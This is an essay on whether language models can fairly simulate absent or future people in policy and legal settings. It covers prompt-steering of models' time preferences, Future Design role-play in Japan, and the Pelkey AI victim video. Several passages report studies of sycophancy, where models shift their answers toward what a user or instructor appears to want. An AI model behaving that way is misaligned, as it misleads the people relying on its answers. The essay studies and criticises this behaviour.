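Many decisions about future people involve giving something up now for a later benefit, so an instructor who can make a simulated respondent more patient can influence its answers to many such questions. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can make models more patient. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13, one cent at a time. Each model had to name the first choice in which it would wait for the later payment.

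The switching point gives a discount factor, which is the value of the later payment as a share of its face value. Someone who is indifferent between 17 cents in one week and 20 cents in four has a factor of 17/20, or 0.85, for the three extra weeks. A higher factor means more patience. The researchers calculated factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so the largest shift a prompt could produce was 0.33.

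They then added one sentence telling the model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, shifted by nearly the maximum. The other ten fell well short of that, and some, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Several were useless for the task in other ways. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, and GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave answers with no clear pattern.

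Prompts that did not mention patience also affected the choices of the two models that followed the instruction. Both favoured later rewards when told to act as a finance minister, and sooner ones when told they were living through a national disaster. A persona can therefore make a respondent more or less patient without anyone intending it. If the planners describe a woman of 2080 as the survivor of a recent flood, they may change how she weighs the next fifty years as well as how she views the sea.

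The sums were tiny and hypothetical, and all 12 models are now old. But the two that could be steered were the ones the researchers classed as reasoning models, and the leading models of late 2026 also reason before they answer. An instructor may also be able to steer a model without using the prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports changing a model's time preference by intervening in its internal calculations, so someone who published the full prompt could still have steered the answer.

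### When the model can infer what the instructor wants

None of these routes depends on sycophancy, which adds another. A model that can infer which answer the instructor hopes for may give it. The planners might reveal their view by pasting in a draft speech in favour of the wall, or by asking a simulated resident, "Don't you agree that we should protect these homes?"

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, used questions of that form to test sycophancy in role-play. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had the model fill in a personality questionnaire to measure how agreeable each one was. In 4,950 prompts, they then stated an opinion on a subject such as ethics or politics and asked for agreement. Agreement scored 100 per cent, partial agreement 50 and disagreement 0. The table shows five of their 13 models.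 A positive correlation in the last column means more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often.

| Model | Average agreement without a persona | Average agreement with personas | Correlation with the persona's agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 5% | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 29% | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 59% | −0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39% | 40% | −0.48 |

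In nine of the 13 models, agreeable personas agreed with the user more than disagreeable ones did, but giving the model a persona lowered its average agreement. Almost all of Llama's personas, including the agreeable ones, agreed with the user less than the plain assistant did. Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona gives the model a position to maintain. Role-play therefore doesn't necessarily increase sycophancy and may reduce it. But an instructor who describes a resident as warm and cooperative may get more agreement than one who describes her as blunt.

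The evidence is limited because all 13 models were small, a program classified the replies largely by keywords, and each model's average depends on how many disagreeable personas the researchers wrote. The prompts also tested only a single exchange, whereas participants in a meeting may argue with a simulated resident for ten minutes.

An instructor can also set the level of sycophancy directly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) made GPT-5.4-mini objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic by changing only its system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see. The strongly sycophantic version had instructions to move towards the user's view whenever the user pushed back. If a simulated resident had such a prompt, people questioning her could easily believe they had persuaded her.

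### The statement written for Christopher Pelkey

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in Chandler, Arizona, in 2021. At his sentencing for manslaughter in May 2025, the court watched a video in which an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey forgave him. As Kim reported in *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* (2025), Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, and no language model composed any of it. Her husband, Tim Wales, and a business partner, Scott Yentzer, used several AI tools to make the likeness from a funeral photograph and about four and a half minutes of video. The instructor's influence was therefore at its maximum, because Stacey Wales knew what she wanted to convey and chose every word.

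Wales wrote her brother a statement that differed from some of her own views. She had not forgiven Horcasitas and, according to the judge, had demanded the maximum sentence. She told Kim that she struggled to write her own statement but that her brother's words came easily, because "I knew what he stood for". The likeness first explained that it was an AI recreation, then said, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." Gault's *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026) recounts that Wales also told a reporter she meant the video to sway the judge.

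The evidence for Pelkey's wishes was mostly about his character. Wales had been close to him and remembered his motto, to love God and love others. She had collected 48 statements from people who knew him, including a teacher and soldiers he had served with. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling at length, adds that Pelkey's brother read the court something Pelkey had written himself, and that the state's lawyers considered the video consistent with it. This makes it plausible that Pelkey would have spoken of forgiveness. But none of it shows what he thought about the man who shot him, and it is even weaker evidence of how long he would have wanted that man to spend in prison.

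The judge, Todd Lang, took the video as evidence on both points. He told the family "I loved that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine. He also said he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence, but the video contained no such request because Wales had not written one into the script. Lang seemed aware of this, since he said the family had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it".

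The judge then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available. The prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven. It is odd that a message of forgiveness preceded a sentence longer than the prosecutors wanted, and nobody can show how the video affected it. Jason Lamm, who defended Horcasitas, believes the video lengthened the sentence, according to Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*. He may be right, because a likeable, forgiving victim can make a killing seem worse, which would work against the mercy the video expressed.

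Lamm did not object at the hearing, and two law professors whom Kim consulted saw little wrong with the video. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the state and the family argued on appeal that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos shown at sentencings. In September 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed. They upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new one.

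The judges allowed the video's genuine footage of Pelkey but objected to presenting his sister's imagined statements as his own. They said, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim thought. The AI label did not help, because the likeness also called itself "a true representation" of Pelkey. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, describes this as a problem of attribution that disclosing the use of AI could not fix.

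### Why absent people are the hard case

Pelkey could not object to the script. Horcasitas, who was harmed by it, had a lawyer and a right to be heard, and he appealed. In most simulations of absent people, no one is in Horcasitas's position. If a simulated resident of 2080 helps persuade the council to build the wall, a taxpayer today may complain about the cost, but she has no better claim than the planners to know what people in 2080 will want.

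With no correct answer to check against, an instructor simulating future people can only keep the set-up that seems most plausible, which is likely to be the one that agrees with what she already believed. If she were simulating living people, she could keep the set-up that came closest to their real answers, and a biased choice would show up as an error. Cummins makes a related point about groups that researchers find hard to reach. If no set-up is reliable for people who are well represented in the training data, simulations of these groups may seem to represent them while making their own views harder to hear.

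Even without knowing the correct answer, an outsider can measure the instructor's influence by repeating the simulation with a different persona, wording or model.

### Safeguards against steering

An instructor can register the set-up, its purpose and the measure of success before running the simulation. Any later change to the prompt would then be visible, which prevents the biased retries described above. Registration does little against a determined sponsor, who can run cheap trials beforehand. For about $170, the planners could test ten set-ups on a thousand simulated residents each, then register the one they liked. An outside body could prevent this by drawing the set-up at random from a long list after registration, as long as the planners had not written the whole list.

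Where human answers exist, Cummins recommends choosing the set-up on one half of the people and testing it on the other. When he tried this with the 500 survey respondents, the best set-up scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. With the 85 people, the chosen set-up matched the correlation in the first half almost exactly but gave −0.02 in the second, where the real figure was 0.36. The method therefore needs a large sample of human answers, which can't be collected from people not yet born.

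Publishing every run is more useful for future people. Cummins suggests a specification curve, a chart that shows the result of each plausible set-up in order of size. For the eight set-ups in the example above, it would show support for the wall ranging from 33 to 67 per cent, with a median of 50. But a sponsor can shift the median by adding similar set-ups. If the planners write three versions of the resident who grew up in the town for every version of the one who moved there at forty, and the versions behave alike, the median rises to 57 even though the planners have published every run.

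Two opposed teams could check each other's lists for bias. The council would give one team that favours the wall and another that favours moving inland the same models and budget, and ask each for the strongest result it could defend. If they reported 67 and 33 per cent support for the wall, the council would learn that the simulation cannot settle the question. If both found a large majority for the same measure, the planners' preferences would probably not explain the result, but an error shared by the models still might. This method would also leave no one to argue for a policy that neither team favoured.

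Hiding the sponsor's view from the model deals with sycophancy, but not with the other ways the sponsor's preferences can enter the simulated voice. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which proposes simulated respondents as a guide to what ordinary people consider reasonable, treats this as a version of demand effects, an old problem in which people in an experiment guess what the researcher wants and provide it. Its remedy is to put each version of a question to the model in a separate session, so the model cannot compare them and work out what the researcher is testing. Someone who doesn't know the sponsor's view could also write the prompt.

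To check whether they have hidden the client's view, the planners could run the same simulation twice, once with a line saying that the client supports the wall and once with a line saying that the client opposes it. If support is 58 per cent in the first run and 44 per cent in the second, the model is adjusting its answer to the client, and the planners should worry about any hints left in their normal prompt.

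Telling the model to resist pressure is simpler but can make it too rigid. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) uses a control prompt in which the model must never change its position because of social pressure. This suits an assistant answering factual questions, but real residents sometimes give way to their neighbours, so a simulated resident that never does is also inaccurate.

### Human spokespeople have the same fault

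Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that people who speak for the absent also choose the sources, the emphasis and often the conclusion. A member of parliament who invokes her grandchildren usually attributes her own views to them. Relatives who predict a patient's wishes are wrong about a third of the time, and some probably have a personal stake in the outcome.

A human spokesperson has a name and a history, so listeners can ask who pays her, what she said last year and how she knows what she claims. But nobody can give her 252 slightly different briefings to see how often her conclusion changes, and asking her again would only show that she remembers her first answer. Anyone who has the prompt, the documents and access to the model can repeat a simulation with one detail changed, which makes its bias easier to measure than hers. Without these materials, the audience hears a speaker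 with no known interests and can't see who instructed it.

A simulation therefore has an advantage over a human spokesperson only if the instructor publishes the set-up and someone with a different view has the time and money to test it. When neither happens, it is easier to catch a named advocate substituting their own preferences. Wales, who wrote her brother's statement, intends to read the same words aloud herself at the new sentencing, which Gault expects to take place before the same judge.

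## Simulated future citizens in policy meetings

Policymakers had people speak for future generations well before chatbots could. In Japan, a method called Future Design, devised by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, has residents and officials join planning discussions as members of a later generation. Saijo (2019) recalls proposing that some living people act as an imaginary future generation, or "Ministry of the Future", and negotiate with everyone else. He then learned that the Iroquois already considered such questions from the viewpoint of the seventh generation after them. Experiments and town meetings that used Future Design are probably the best guide to what AI characters from the future could add to a policy meeting.

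### How people play their descendants

*Future Design* (Saijo, 2025) describes a workshop with three stages. Participants first plan from the present. They then review earlier generations' decisions and imagine what those generations could have done differently. Finally, they imagine being transported to a year such as 2050, at their current age and with their own memories, and write a "future history" of how their community got there.

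The first trial outside a classroom was in 2015 in Yahaba, a town of about 28,000 people in north-eastern Japan. *The Promise of Future Design*, by Masters and Ramakrishnan, describes how half the participants thought about 2060 from the present, while the other half put on ceremonial robes and spoke as people of 2060, and the two groups then negotiated over the town's priorities. In a 2017 version, every participant took both points of view. Other cities, including Kyoto, have since tried the method, and Japan's Ministry of Finance set up a Future Design group in 2023.

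Yahaba's water charges show how hard it is to isolate the effect of the role-play. Ritsuji Yoshioka, a town official, describes the case in Japan SPOTLIGHT. The waterworks were over 50 years old, but when the town asked 1,000 residents for their views, the 954 who answered wanted lower charges and safe, good-tasting water. A group of volunteers called the waterworks supporters wanted the same things at first. After touring treatment plants, tasting the water and discussing the risks of old pipes, they recommended adding 200 yen to the charges as a reserve for the future.

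They made that recommendation before doing any role-play. Japan for Sustainability reports the view among them that "our generation must also pay the costs". The supporters later took on the role of people in 2060 and discussed how to pay for replacing the pipes every 70 years. That would take much more money than the extra 200 yen, which would cover only a few hundred metres of pipe. They also brought up road maintenance, which Yoshioka says had never happened in ordinary workshops. He credits the role-play, and he may be right, but the supporters had also had more time to learn about the subject, and no similar group continued without the role.

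### A game with one seat for the future

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested the method in a laboratory with 180 students at Kochi University of Technology. The students formed groups of three, and five groups in a row made up a chain. Each group had ten minutes to choose option A or option B and divide the money among its members. The first group in a chain received 3,600 yen for choosing A or 2,700 for choosing B. Each choice of A reduced both amounts by 900 yen for later groups in the chain, while B left them unchanged. If all five groups chose A, they would get 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, a total of 9,000, compared with 13,500 if they all chose B.

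In seven of the twelve chains, one student in each group drew a card that made them the negotiator for later groups. The negotiator still received a share of their own group's money. B was chosen by 21 of the 35 groups with a negotiator (60 per cent), compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one (28 per cent).

The evidence is weaker than it would be from 60 independent groups, because each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The chains without a negotiator had 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 B choices, and those with one had 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Kamijo and colleagues treated the groups as independent and reported a p-value of 0.019. If each chain is treated as one unit instead, there are 792 ways to pick which five of the 12 chains go without a negotiator, and 39 of them give a gap at least this large, so the p-value is 0.049. The effect is probably real, but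 the experiment needs to be repeated with more chains.

### Knowledge or a change of outlook

Every student saw the same table of payments, and later groups would obviously want more money, so the negotiators had no special knowledge of the people they spoke for. The card changed only whose interests the negotiators were supposed to pursue.

Students who sat beside a negotiator changed their minds too, as shown by the opinions they expressed before their group's decision.

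| Student | Supported option B |
|---|---|
| In a group without a negotiator | 21 of 75 (28%) |
| Beside a negotiator | 36 of 67 (54%) |
| Negotiator | 23 of 33 (70%) |

Overall, support for B was 28 per cent without negotiators and 59 per cent with them. The negotiators' own opinions account for about 14 points of that 31-point difference, and the opinions of the students beside them account for about 17.

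The card seems to have mattered most in the groups with the least concern for others. Kamijo and colleagues used a questionnaire to identify students who tend to share fairly. Among groups made up entirely of these students, 8 of 14 chose B with a negotiator and 7 of 16 without one. Among the remaining groups, 13 of 21 chose B with a negotiator and none of 9 without one. The samples are small, and the students may have done what they thought their professors wanted, as the researchers acknowledge.

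The University of Osaka (2025) describes a survey about water charges in which participants answered a set of questions as themselves, read about Future Design, and then answered again as people of 2050. They were more willing to accept higher charges the second time, although nobody had told them what people in 2050 would want. This also suggests a change of outlook. How they imagined society in 2050 affected how much their answers changed. Because everyone answered in the same order, some of the change may have come from thinking about the questions twice or from guessing the purpose of the exercise.

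Saijo has noticed that older people are often better at playing future citizens, though he gives no figures. Young participants tended to describe flying cars and gadgets, while older ones had more creative ideas about how society might work. He thinks this is because older people do not expect to be alive in 2050, so they worry less about their own place in it. If he is right, the benefit here too comes from outlook, since older people know no more about 2050 than young people do.

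The change may also last. About six months after one Yahaba workshop, participants who had played future people told interviewers that they felt "no conflict" between that role and being present-day residents. They presumably had not learned anything about what people in 2060 will want, so Kevin Jae's complaint that such exercises mirror the present still applies. But it matters much less for a method meant to make living people more generous.

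### Four characters from 2040

At the European Commission's Brussels workshop, participants questioned AI characters instead of playing future people themselves. The characters, named Zane, Rowan, Nova and Cypher, answered through devices called orbs. The organisers supplied prompts on what the characters cared about and which policies might help them, but the conversations soon moved on to political systems, the meaning of life and spirituality.

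EU Policy Lab based the characters and their belongings on a horizon scan, a search for early signs of technological, political and social change. Participants wanted this reassurance that the future they were shown was not arbitrary. But a scan can at most make it plausible that somebody in 2040 will own a "sensory limitation visor", one of the objects in the backpacks, and it cannot show whether Zane would value the quiet or resent having to wear it. This may be why participants still found the characters' values too uncertain to design policy around.

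The objects led to the richest discussions. Participants had to work out together what a bar of silver soap or an "emotional sync patch" was for and what kind of person would carry it. The characters' answers sometimes seemed too specific and left less room for other interpretations, and some conversations began to feel like interrogations. Participants still found the characters engaging, and occasionally irritating, enough to keep talking to them.

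This is the workshop organisers' candid impression, not a measurement. Participants also met the objects first, when everything was new, so the order may have favoured the objects.

One explanation that fits is Huanxing Chen's argument in *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) that simulations built on language models have inherited the question-and-answer format of chatbots, which encourages policymakers to consume answers when they ought to be exploring possibilities. On this view, a more accurate Zane would not have solved the problem. The participants had to do the exploring themselves with soap because it doesn't answer questions.

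People who want to represent animals and ecosystems in planning face a similar choice. *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (2026) found in discussions that participants could express non-human perspectives without giving them a voice or a body. When designers added a voice, its sound, realism and manner of interaction affected how much authority people thought it had. A calm, lifelike simulated citizen of 2040 could therefore seem more authoritative than a crude one based on the same evidence.

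### The missing comparison with human role-play

Nobody appears to have compared AI characters from the future with people playing the same roles. Fulay and Roy suggested such a comparison for their simulated stakeholders but did not run it. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) comes closer by randomly assigning 1,654 Americans to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a stranger in the future, or an AI-written letter from their own future child. This design can separate the effect of a family tie from the effect of hearing from any future person, but no group heard from a human playing the role or played it themselves.

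Future Design may work in large part because people play the role of future citizens themselves. If an AI plays that role, everyone in the room only listens. In the Kochi game, that would remove the 14 points that came from the negotiators changing their own minds and leave, at best, the 17 points from the students who listened to them. Even those 17 points might shrink, because the students were listening to a peer who gave up some of her own money whenever she won the argument. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) raises the related objection that AI proxies for voters could weaken democracy even if they predicted voters' judgements well, because people would no longer change their preferences by taking part in politics.

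One experiment suggests that listening to an AI may do little to change people's views. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) had 1,200 people talk to a chatbot or read a fixed statement. The messages used several strategies, including an appeal to people's connection with their future selves, but people's stance on environmentally friendly behaviour barely changed. Simulated people exposed to the same messages shifted significantly, so organisers who tested a future citizen on simulated ministers would probably overestimate its effect on real ones. However, the chatbots did not play future citizens, and a single persuasive message differs from an afternoon's workshop.

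Researchers could use the Kochi game to run the missing comparison. One set of chains would have a student negotiator, another an AI that speaks for later groups, and a third a printed reminder that later groups exist. Participants would play for real money, and the later groups would be real people. If the AI did no better than the reminder, there would be little reason to build a simulated spokesperson.

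### AI Voice and its four roles

The "AI Voice" proposal to let AI speak for future generations in meetings predates the Brussels workshop. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review article *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) also apply it to the natural world. One of their examples is a World Wildlife Fund exhibition in London, where an AI narrator described what might happen to nature in Britain with and without urgent action.

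They separate the right to speak in a meeting from the right to take part in its decision. An AI system may have neither right, either one, or both, which gives four roles. The examples below apply these roles to the coastal town that must choose between building a sea wall and moving inland.

| Role | May speak | May decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Reserves half an hour of each council meeting for effects on residents of 2080 |
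| Consultant | Yes | No | Tells the council how each policy would affect those residents |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Divides the flood budget between projects according to set criteria |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Argues for moving inland and casts a vote |

Scheuermann and Aristidou are more cautious about the two roles in which an AI system can make decisions, because these raise questions about who bears moral and legal responsibility. They want stakeholders and experts to choose which rights the system gets. They also want developers to disclose where the training data came from, and users to know enough about AI to question what it produces. Here the stakeholders are residents of 2080, who cannot help choose the system's rights.

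Others have since suggested similar systems for international bodies. *AI Agents in Global Governance* (Albrecht, 2025), by the designer of "Ask Amina", quotes researchers at a United Nations University institute in Macau who imagine AI proxies for future generations in climate decisions. Albrecht insists that AI should "augment rather than replace" people's own participation, which he calls a right in itself, and that communities must be able to opt out of being simulated. These safeguards are meaningful for refugees, but people born in 2080 can neither take part in today's decisions nor opt out of being simulated in them.

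Saijo's proposals for international bodies use human role-players. He wants the United Nations' planned envoy for future generations to have delegates of all ages speak as imaginary future people. He and his co-authors suggested that heads of government at the 2022 G7 summit discuss current problems as if they were the leaders of 2050, but the G7 had not tried this when he wrote in 2025.

### Would future people accept an AI representative?

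In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams begin with the political theorist Michael Saward's view that a representative claims to speak for certain people, who can accept or reject that claim. Future people cannot do either, so Byskov and Hyams propose a weaker test, which is whether we can reasonably expect that future people would approve of the representation if they could. They compare this to a relative making a decision for an unconscious patient.

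Byskov and Hyams look for two qualities in anyone who represents future people on climate policy. Representatives should have lived with the effects of climate change or similar hazards, because some knowledge comes only from experience. They should also be motivated to represent future people fairly. Since anyone can pretend to care, Byskov and Hyams rely on psychological evidence that shared experience encourages empathy and that empathy encourages people to help. They conclude that the best representatives are members of communities that climate change has already harmed.

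A language model may have been trained on thousands of accounts of floods, but it has no experience of losing a home in one. Any concern its output shows for people in 2080 depends on its training and its prompt, and whoever instructs it can rewrite the prompt in a minute.

A defender could reply that future people might care more about a representative's accuracy than its experiences. They might, but nobody can show that the AI represents them accurately. The reply is also a guess about what people in 2080 would value, which is what is in doubt.

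This uncertainty also applies to human candidates. Someone who lived through the German floods of 2021 knows what a flood is like, but doesn't know what people in 2080 will want done about the next one. Residents who grew up behind the wall might also reject a representative who had argued for moving inland, whatever her experience. Byskov and Hyams accept that some future people might prefer a charming or deceitful representative.

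One objection comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that imaginary agreement adds nothing to the claim that an arrangement is fair. If he is right, what matters is whether someone gives fair consideration to future people's interests. An AI system could help with that without being anyone's representative, for example by checking a plan for flood risks that the council has overlooked.

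### Misrepresenting the future and neglecting it

People in power can fail future generations through misrepresentation, which is getting their interests wrong, or negligence, which is giving those interests too little weight (Setälä, 2024, *The Politics of Non-Existence*). For example, a planner misrepresents the residents of 2080 by claiming without evidence that they will value a sea wall, and a council neglects them if it knows the wall will probably fail but does nothing because an election is coming. In a 2026 report on democratic institutions and climate change, Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues find that electoral cycles and political incentives reward short-term thinking, which can lead to negligence, and that the precise interests of future generations are difficult to determine, which can lead to misrepresentation.

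The council may neglect the future by leaving it off its agenda, failing to investigate what its policies will do, or ignoring the evidence it hears.

A facilitator deals with the agenda and makes no claim about what residents of 2080 want, so it can hardly misrepresent them and, unlike a representative, it does not need their approval. But the council could get much the same benefit from a standing item on its agenda.

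A consultant can supply the missing investigation. Its advice is most reliable when it describes consequences, such as how often the street will flood. When it speaks as a resident of 2080 and states her wishes, it is much more likely to misrepresent them, partly because models tend to give people of other times present-day values. Models may also add opinions of their own. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that language models generally express more concern for sustainability than the average German survey respondent. A simulated citizen's plea for strict climate policy may therefore seem to express what future people want when it only reflects the model's usual opinions.

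If an optimizer made the decision, the council could not hear the evidence and then ignore it. But somebody would still have to choose the optimizer's criteria, and counting protected houses will lead to different projects from counting protected lives. Scheuermann and Aristidou are therefore too generous when they say that such a system would decide objectively. An optimizer also has no right to speak, so it never makes a public claim about future people that anyone could dispute, and by Saward's standard it hardly represents them.

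A collaborator has a vote, but the vote does little when neglect is at its worst. Suppose an AI system joins eight human councillors and always votes for the option that is better for 2080. Its vote matters only if the others split four to four. If each councillor independently supports that option with probability p, the chance of a tie is

C(8, 4) × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁴,

where C(8, 4) = 70 is the number of ways to choose four councillors out of eight. The chance is 27 per cent when p is 0.5 but only about 5 per cent when p is 0.2. The town could give the AI more votes, but an unelected program could then overrule elected councillors on the strength of wishes that nobody can verify.

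### Who can hold the council to account

Future people cannot vote a council out or complain about what it says in their name, so Setälä looks for ways living people can hold decision-makers to account on their behalf. Courts have heard challenges to governments' climate policies brought for future generations. From 2001 to 2006, Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations who could delay legislation. Parliament abolished the post after one term, officially because of doubts about the commissioner's legitimacy, though Setälä suspects his views had offended powerful present-day interests.

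An AI character is in a much weaker position than that commissioner. It has no legal powers unless the council grants them, and the council can end the conversation whenever it likes. It can ask awkward questions, but only journalists, voters or judges can hold the council accountable for bad answers.

Setälä thinks Future Design can provide a little accountability, because participants have to justify their choices to people who speak for the future. The role-players are also fellow residents, so a councillor who dismisses one may meet her again the next day, but he faces no social consequences for dismissing an orb.

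A simulated citizen could even make it easier for the council to neglect future people, by letting it say that it had consulted them. Low and colleagues warn that AI agents that misrepresent their users could distort collective decisions while creating an appearance of broad participation, and that the people affected might never notice. Those users can at least read what an agent wrote in their name, which people who don't yet exist cannot do.

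### What defenders can still say

Defenders can concede that an AI character doesn't represent anyone and still want it in policy meetings. They can cite Setälä's own conclusion that people in democracies do care about the future, but in the wrong way or not quite enough. If so, many councillors already want to treat residents of 2080 decently and might act differently if they understood what each policy would do. A simulation can inform these councillors, though it can't make the others care.

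Defenders can also point to the Kochi game, where negotiators influenced their groups without knowing anything special about the people they spoke for. This suggests that a voice from the future might not have to be accurate to be useful. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) reports something similar in emergency planning, where simulations helped officials reason together about complicated situations but worked less well as forecasts. The benefit depended on fitting the simulation to how the institution already worked.

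Defenders could also combine the two methods. Residents would play the people of 2080, and an AI system would answer their factual questions, such as how high the sea might be or how old the water pipes would be. Participants would still go through the change of outlook that seems to make Future Design work, and nobody would need to rely on software to determine what future people want. This would avoid most of the objections to simulated citizens such as Zane.

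*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* also cautions that people may overlook a model's errors and biases as they come to trust it. That risk would remain, since role-players busy imagining 2080 are unlikely to check the model's sources. The AI would also have to be more useful than a printed briefing with the same facts. Organisers could test this by giving half the groups the briefing and half the AI, then comparing their decisions.
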